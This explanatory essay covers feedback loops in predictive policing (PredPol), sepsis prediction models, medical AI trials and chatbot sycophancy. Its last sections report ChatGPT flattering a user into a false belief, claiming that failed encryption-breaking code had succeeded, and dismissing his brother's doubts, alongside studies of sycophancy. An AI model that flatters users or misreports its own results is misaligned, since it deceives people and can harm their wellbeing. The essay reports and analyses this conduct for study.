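Ensign and colleagues propose discounting each incident that police discover according to how likely they were to be in that place. If the officer goes to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to either, the records show nine crimes in A and one in B. If the software then discards 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, it keeps an average of 0.9 crimes from each, which is the correct one-to-one ratio. Reported incidents don't need this discount.

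This is an old idea from survey statistics, where researchers give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Hardy and colleagues used similar weights in their experiments with coloured dots.

A police department could apply the discount by filtering records before they enter PredPol, without changing the software itself. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with 300 one-year runs. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value. The filter kept the share around the correct value, though it was still noisy.

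The discount removes only the error caused by where the police go. If officers in one area search more people per hour, or record offences they would overlook elsewhere, the filtered data will still be skewed, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may then fail. The discount also requires officers to visit every area at least sometimes, and the software must have the probability of each visit. PredPol put only the top 20 squares on the map, and officers went when they had time.

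### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map of 20 squares per shift. A random draw decided which map the officers got, and neither they nor their commanders knew that there were two sources. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

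The researchers also ran silent tests, comparing forecasts with crimes on days when officers did not have those forecasts, so that patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the targeted crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm predicted reported property crime better than the analyst did.

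The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. On days with the algorithm's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the number the researchers' model predicts without those patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, calls this one "Promising" but misreports the result as a 7.4% reduction per 1,000 minutes compared with the analysts' maps.

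The reduction for the analysts' maps was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The raw counts in the Foothill division were nearly equal, with 346 of the targeted crimes on its 62 days with the algorithm and 347 on its 62 days with the analyst.

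The 7.4% has another problem. The maps officers used were chosen at random, but the time they spent in the squares depended on how busy they were. If officers have less spare time on days with more crime, days with more patrolling will show less crime even if the patrols deter nobody.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trials to look for bias in arrests. Black, Latino and white people each made up about the same share of arrests with either map, and total arrests in the divisions hardly changed. But inside the squares, police made far more arrests with the algorithm's map than with the analyst's (61 versus 33 in Foothill, and 208 versus 102 in Southwest). The researchers attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's squares, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower.

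This answers a narrower question than the one Lum and Isaac raised. It compares the software with analysts who worked from the same department's records, so it would not reveal a bias common to both. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell from the study whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The algorithm also didn't use the arrests as input; it used crimes mostly reported by the public. The trials therefore ran PredPol under the conditions in which the urn model predicts the least trouble. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for software that uses arrests or offences where officers have discretion.

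Mohler and Brantingham, who worked on both studies, founded PredPol. They disclosed this in the report of the trials, and several of their results are unflattering to the product, but their stake in the outcome means the studies were not independent checks. Isaac describes a randomised trial of a different forecasting system in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime.

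### What outsiders could and couldn't check

The first substantial outside check in Los Angeles came eight years after the department began using PredPol. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) tried to find out whether more police time in the squares led to less vehicle crime, the only kind of crime the department then used PredPol to forecast.

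The inspector general had to give up because two computer systems recorded different totals for the time officers spent in the squares. For the Devonshire area, one system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other recorded 901. For the Harbor area, the figures were 9 hours and 373. The two squares with the most logged time in January 2019 both contained police buildings. About 74% of that month's 24,247 visits lasted less than a minute, so most of them were probably officers driving past.

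These records matter for the feedback loop as well as for the crime figures, because the correction by Ensign and colleagues depends on knowing where police were likely to be. Los Angeles could not establish where its officers had been.

In 2021, the news organisation The Markup analysed 5.9 million of the forecasts, covering 38 US cities and counties. Reporters at Gizmodo had found them on an unsecured server. In 84% of these places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 74%, the least-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of white residents.

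MacDonald replied that neighbourhoods got more forecasts because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's data can't show whether this is true, because a map that follows real differences in victimisation could look the same as one that follows past policing. Telling them apart would take a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, such as the drug survey used in Oakland.

The analysis showed that some customers had moved towards the risky end of the table. PredPol told police departments not to forecast drug offences, but made nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey.

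The Markup also found no strong link between forecasts and arrests in the 11 departments that provided arrest records. This is weak evidence against a loop, because hardly any department would say how its officers had used the forecasts. Forecasts can't start a loop if officers ignore them, and in Plainfield, New Jersey, records showed that officers responded to less than 2% of them.

### Has anyone seen a runaway loop?

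None of these studies observed a feedback loop in the field, or could have ruled one out. Parts of the mechanism are visible in the higher arrests in the Los Angeles squares when the algorithm chose them, and in some departments' use of PredPol for offences that officers mostly discover themselves. No study has followed the same neighbourhoods for years, with reliable patrol records and a separate measure of crime, and shown the forecasts moving away from that measure.

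The trials also contain a small hint of the opposite effect. When officers patrolled the algorithm's squares in Southwest, the share of crimes that fell inside them dropped from 4.7% to 3.9%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but we would expect it if patrols deterred burglars. In that case, acting on a useful forecast makes it look less accurate, as can also happen with predictions in hospitals.

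Police departments mostly abandoned PredPol because of cost and doubts about its usefulness, rather than concerns about feedback loops. About 50 departments were using it in 2019, according to an estimate in MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Los Angeles announced changes to the programme in October 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019), and dropped it in spring 2020, with the police chief citing the cost. The Markup quotes the inspector general, Mark Smith, as saying of the attempt to measure whether it worked, "we really couldn't tell". Of the 13 departments that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using the software. One police sergeant said it gave officers information they already had.

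The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its engineers went to SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and already owned a rival forecasting product, HunchLab. HunchLab's developer had tried to limit the feedback problem by leaving out drug crimes and prostitution, adding information such as lighting and school timetables, and spreading the forecasts across the city. It is unclear whether that made patrols fairer.

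Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or their personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places, so European police can still use software like PredPol. The United States has no equivalent federal ban, and the rules vary by city. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, banned predictive policing in 2020.

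## Hospital predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

A hospital record depends partly on what doctors suspected, much as a police record depends partly on where officers patrolled. Besides the patient's temperature and blood pressure, it includes the tests and drugs that staff ordered. Software that predicts illness from such records can score well by detecting what the staff already think. Once doctors act on its predictions, they change the patient outcomes that the hospital will later use to judge the software.

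The best-documented example is software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that causes the patient's organs to begin to fail. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning would help. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

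### What the Epic model learned to predict

The first version combined items from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and updated it several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, a score of 6 or more set off an alert. One item was antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

The cases Epic used to develop the model had a similar problem. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model there, explains that Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. If everyone had missed a case, the model would have learned that similar patients did not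 have sepsis.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 4, and two without it have scores of 6 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A doctor then becomes worried about the patient with the 4 and orders antibiotics, and the order raises that patient's score to 7. All four pairs are now in the right order and the AUROC is 1, but the higher score gave the doctor no new information because it reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

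### Taking the doctors' judgement out of the score

External validation means testing a system on data from another place or period, preferably by people other than its developers. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, whose patients Epic had not used to build it. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of US health agencies and found an AUROC of 0.63.

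The model set off alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. That is probably the most informative number for a warning system, because these are the patients an alert might have helped.

Singh doesn't think Epic made a mistake in its analysis. The two groups disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. But a definition of sepsis based on clinicians' actions will favour a model that follows those actions.

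Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) went further in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospitals. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. They then scored the model three times, using less of the record each time.

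| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than picking patients at random, since about 5% of all stays involved sepsis.

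The 0.87 includes predictions made after the patient had developed sepsis, which are useless as warnings. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is harder to interpret, but part of it comes from removing traces of the doctors' suspicion. When Kamran and colleagues cut off the record just before the blood culture, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is strong, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they cut it off before fluids.

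But the model also had less information earlier in the stay. The median record contained 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell at the earlier point, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, 9 points of the Epic model's 15-point drop could be due to the earlier timing, and the other 6 to its reliance on what doctors had done.

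Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that some of the model's data probably encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally". Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), know of only one study that points to better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it compared different periods and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts saved nobody.

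### A new version, and alerts that can confirm themselves

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible algorithm, and hospitals can train it on their own records. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

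The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Andrew Wong was also the lead author in 2021. Across sites, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first relevant order, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

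But the new version's alerts were live during this test, so they could have affected who counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient needs both worsening organ function and a suspected infection. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if the records showed a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys were failing for a reason other than infection, an alert might lead a cautious doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics. The patient would then meet the definition, and the alert would count as correct.

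The opposite error is also possible. A patient with untreated sepsis never meets the definition, so if the doctors and the model both miss the case, the records show that both were right.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy, but give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The first reason is helpful but not conclusive, since the rate could stay the same even if different patients were recorded as having sepsis. The second doesn't rule out feedback through the training data. All four sites had trained the new version on their own past records, and if those records dated from when the old alerts were in use, the old model may have influenced what the new one learned.

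A hospital can avoid the effect of live alerts by running the model silently, as researchers did with the crime forecasts in Los Angeles. Dutta and colleagues did this for 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other definitions. Under Sepsis-3, it stayed the same when they excluded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate test. So the new model seems to detect something before doctors start treatment, although it may still benefit from their earlier suspicions.

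The result also depends on how researchers count the predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently tested a general version of the new model, without local training, at three Massachusetts hospitals. They first evaluated it in the usual way, with one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

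This method does not count false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse or doctor experiences, though neither method is right for every purpose.

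### Why a correct alarm can look false

A silent test measures a model's predictions while nobody acts on them. An alert is meant to make people act, and if they succeed, the predicted event doesn't happen.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will suffer organ failure unless someone treats them early. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those in danger. In a silent test, where staff don't see the alerts, 60% of the alerts are right and the model finds 60% of the cases. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and early treatment prevents organ failure in half of the 60. Only 30 flagged patients suffer organ failure, along with the 40 whom the model missed. In the records, 30% of the alerts appear right, and the model appears to have found 30 of 70 cases, or 43%. If treatment had prevented organ failure in all 60, every alert would look false.

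Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced this effect in a simulation with a published hospital model. They changed the data as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and some of those treatments had worked. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's AUROC, even though its predictions stayed the same. They warn that a hospital might respond by changing or abandoning a model that is saving lives.

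A sepsis alert can distort the model's score in both directions. The culture and antibiotics that follow the alert make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, but any organ failure they prevent makes this less likely. A hospital can't determine from the model's score alone which effect is larger.

### Why a harmful prediction can look accurate

When a treatment is scarce or has harsh side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients who seem likely to live longer. A prediction that a patient will die can then help cause the death, because it can lead doctors to withhold the treatment.

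van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them, and decides to choose those with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones do.

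The paper describes the example without numbers, so suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and only 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides who is treated |
|---|---|---|
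| Slow-growing tumours, alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, and their deaths raised the model's score by widening the gap between the two groups it was ranking.

Another common check, calibration, would have shown that something had changed. It compares the percentages a model predicts with what actually happens. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful. In the situation they study, a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it makes no difference to patients, either because nobody's treatment changed or because it changed only for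 people whom the treatment doesn't affect.

The paper's proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Its simulations also produced harmful models with good scores when treatment effects were of ordinary size. The paper contains no patient data, so it doesn't show how often harmful models score well in practice. But doctors do use scores in the way it describes, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

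### What retraining does to these records

Hospitals often respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining the model on newer records. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model would predict that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. It would then be perfectly calibrated, and the drop in accuracy, which was the only warning sign, would be gone. The new records also contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy, so retraining on them could not show that radiotherapy works.

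Retraining harms the organ failure model in a different way. In the silent test, 60% of flagged patients suffered organ failure. After the alerts began, only 30% did, so a model retrained on the later records would rate the same patients as half as risky. If that put them below the threshold for an alert, doctors would stop treating them early and the rate would go back up to 60%. The hospital could then alternate between a model that works and one that underestimates risk because it was trained on patients who were treated early.

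A hospital can reduce this problem by recording who received which treatment and estimating what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues offer formulas for doing this that recovered the model's true accuracy in their simulations. The formulas depend on a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons the records may not contain.

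### Randomising who gets the AI

The more reliable solution is a randomized trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. This comparison does not require measuring the model's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a model becomes ethically questionable once it is part of standard care, so the best time for such a trial is before a hospital comes to depend on the model.

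In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. About 106,000 women took part. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

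The researchers' main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, often because the woman notices a symptom. A tumour that both the AI and the radiologists overlook is still counted if it is found in that period. The Sepsis-3 figures, by contrast, leave out untreated cases of sepsis.

Women screened with the AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with the AI to almost a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than the usual method, and it did. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without increasing false alarms.

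The trial's other headline result is that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. This result depends more on the AI's own findings. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and another 82 and 93, respectively, appeared later. Some cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and the AI had prevented no interval cancers, its detection rate would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. There is no reason to think the extra cancers were all harmless, but the number of interval cancers is the better test because it doesn't depend on how many of them were.

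### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

The Swedish trial compared the AI with radiologists whose skills came from years of unaided work. Future trials may not be able to make that comparison. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to an AI may gradually lose the eye for detail they need to notice its mistakes. Gitau offers no measurements, but a study of colonoscopies does.

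In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI that points out possible growths. Doctors then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

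A drop of 6 percentage points is large, and the 19 doctors were all highly experienced. They may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The doctors were also much busier in the later period, when the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the AI, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. Loss of skill doesn't easily explain a lower rate when the AI was helping, so part of the drop probably came from the workload or from differences between the patients.

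Nobody knew how many patients really had adenomas, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. If such losses are real, a hospital that compares doctors with and without AI after years of routine use will find a larger benefit from AI than one that does so at the start, partly because the unaided doctors have become worse.

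## A chatbot and its user who confirm each other's beliefs

A private conversation with a chatbot may never bring in outside evidence. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot develops it, and the user takes the reply as a reason to believe the idea more strongly. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns some things that neither its software nor its doctors decided, such as whether a patient survived.

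Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in such a conversation in May 2025. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness. The New York Times analysed his transcript of more than 3,000 pages, and DT Next also published the article, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

### Fifty reality checks from one chatbot

Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain the number pi. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within days they had a theory in which numbers change over time. Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

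Brooks hadn't finished high school and doubted that he could have made a major discovery. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The answers were hardly independent of one another, because they all came from the same chatbot and built on the same conversation.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to break standard encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had no training in programming, so he couldn't tell. The Times showed the work to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, who found that it mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

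ChatGPT then told Brooks to warn the authorities and drafted the messages. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, but only one person responded, asking for proof. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious the findings were, so even the lack of interest seemed to support the theory.

Some of Brooks's friends were excited, but they had mostly seen screenshots of ChatGPT's own claims. His older brother told him to snap out of it. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks told ChatGPT what his brother had said and received a long message that included reasons why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur. His brother's judgement was independent, but Brooks let the chatbot assess it.

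Clinicians disagree about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes the role of cannabis. A therapist who began seeing him in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. They had different evidence, since Vasan read what he wrote at the time and the therapist met him after he had stopped believing it. "AI psychosis", the popular name for such cases, is not a recognised diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause them.

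### Why Gemini gave a different answer

On 24 May, Brooks described the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, in a new conversation. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent the next half hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the results were false.

To test whether Gemini was the better chatbot, the Times gave parts of the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, and asked each for the next reply. Both went along with the theory much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

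So Gemini was useful because it started fresh, not because it was a different brand. On 24 May, it received the whole fantastic claim at once, without the earlier messages that had made each step seem reasonable. The test used fewer than 20 messages of context, so even a short excerpt of the conversation was enough to remove this advantage. Some developers apply the same principle by having a fresh session review an AI agent's work.

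The wording of the question also mattered. Milton reports that Brooks had asked Gemini about the theory about a week earlier, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. Brooks took this as support, although the answer didn't address whether the theory was viable. He later realised that his questions had been leading, and on 24 May he asked what the odds were that he was wrong.

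The Times's test was small, and it doesn't show how ChatGPT itself would have answered the same neutral question in a new conversation. Even then, the user's earlier chats might have influenced the answer, because earlier in 2025 OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory, on by default, that carries over information from previous chats.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its replies less accurate. It arises partly because companies train models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to give high ratings to replies that praise them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. Brooks started his conversation the following month.

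Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. An earlier version of the study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models told the writer they weren't in 51% of cases, on average. The readers' verdict isn't ground truth, and they too had heard only one side, but the writers hadn't chosen them for being agreeable.

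The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to one that didn't simply endorse their actions. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. According to The Decoder, neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed the effect.

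People also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If a company judges its chatbot by such ratings, sycophancy will look like an improvement. Training on the ratings then makes the next version more sycophantic, so each user's conversation is part of a larger feedback loop between the company and all its users.

### How a rational user can be misled

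By the end, Brooks was sleeping and eating badly, and it is tempting to blame the whole episode on poor reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that good reasoning would not have been enough. They simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and who talks to a chatbot about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% sure of it. Each round has four steps:

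1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces, chosen at random.
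4. The user updates their belief in light of the reply.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

Suppose a user doesn't know about sycophancy and takes every reply as an honest, random piece of evidence. Evidence of danger is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each reply that reports such evidence multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. Each reply that reports evidence of safety divides the odds by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds and gets twelve more replies for danger than for safety, the odds rise to about 130 to 1, because 1.5¹² ≈ 130, and the user is 99.2% sure of the false belief that vaccines are dangerous.

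An impartial chatbot rarely produces a lead of twelve for the falsehood. The chance is (0.4 / 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation goes on forever. A sycophantic chatbot makes it more likely because its replies depend on what the user already believes. If q is the user's confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is:

πq + 0.4(1 − π)

With a sycophancy rate of 50%, the chance that a reply will support the falsehood is 45% at the start, so the conversation still leans slightly towards the truth. But if the first two replies happen to be misleading, the user is 69% sure of the falsehood, and the chance that the next reply will support it rises to 55%. When the user is 99% sure, the chance is about 70%. Misleading replies early on can therefore lead to a firm false belief, even though the chatbot has no goal of persuading the user. As a rough guide to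 real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in several leading models.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, whatever the user thought. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero, so false statements explain only part of the harm.

They then tried two remedies, restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy. The warned user knew how the chatbot chose its replies but had to work out the sycophancy rate from the conversation.

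| Chatbot | User | How often the user became sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Not warned | Rises with the sycophancy rate, up to 50% of conversations |
| True statements only | Not warned | Less often, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10% |
| Can invent evidence | Warned | Much less often, but more than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 10% to 50% |
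| True statements only | Warned | Less often than without a warning, but more than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 20% and above |

Restricting the chatbot to true statements doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which truths to report. If each piece of evidence independently points the right way 60% of the time, a chatbot with two pieces to choose from has at least one that points the wrong way 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

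The warning works best against extreme sycophancy. When nearly every reply agrees with the user, the user notices and stops learning from the chatbot. At moderate rates, the replies contain enough real information to be worth listening to, and some users still end up with false beliefs. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased choice of facts is harder to detect than made-up evidence.

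### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation's most important omission is any other source of information, such as a friend, a book or an expert. Suppose the user also gets one honest piece of outside evidence per round, as strong as one of the chatbot's replies. By the same arithmetic, with an unwarned user and a sycophancy rate of 50%, the two sources together pull the user towards the truth on average, as long as the user is less than 80% sure of the falsehood. Above 80%, the chatbot's replies outweigh the outside evidence. An outside opinion would therefore help most in the first days, and only if the user doesn't do what Brooks did with his brother's opinion and ask the chatbot to explain it away.

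Starting at 50% also makes it easy for the user to go wrong. If the user started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the idea, reaching 99% confidence would take a lead of 29 misleading replies instead of twelve. Most people would presumably start with even longer odds against having broken the world's encryption.

The simulation also leaves out loneliness, excitement, lack of sleep and affection for the chatbot. It shows that a feedback loop can mislead someone who reasons well, but its percentages don't measure how many real users are misled.

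### What the transcripts of affected users contain

Records of real conversations provide some of the evidence that the simulation lacks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. The researchers had an AI model label every message for 28 kinds of behaviour. In a sample of 560 labels, the AI agreed with the majority of the human labellers 78% of the time.

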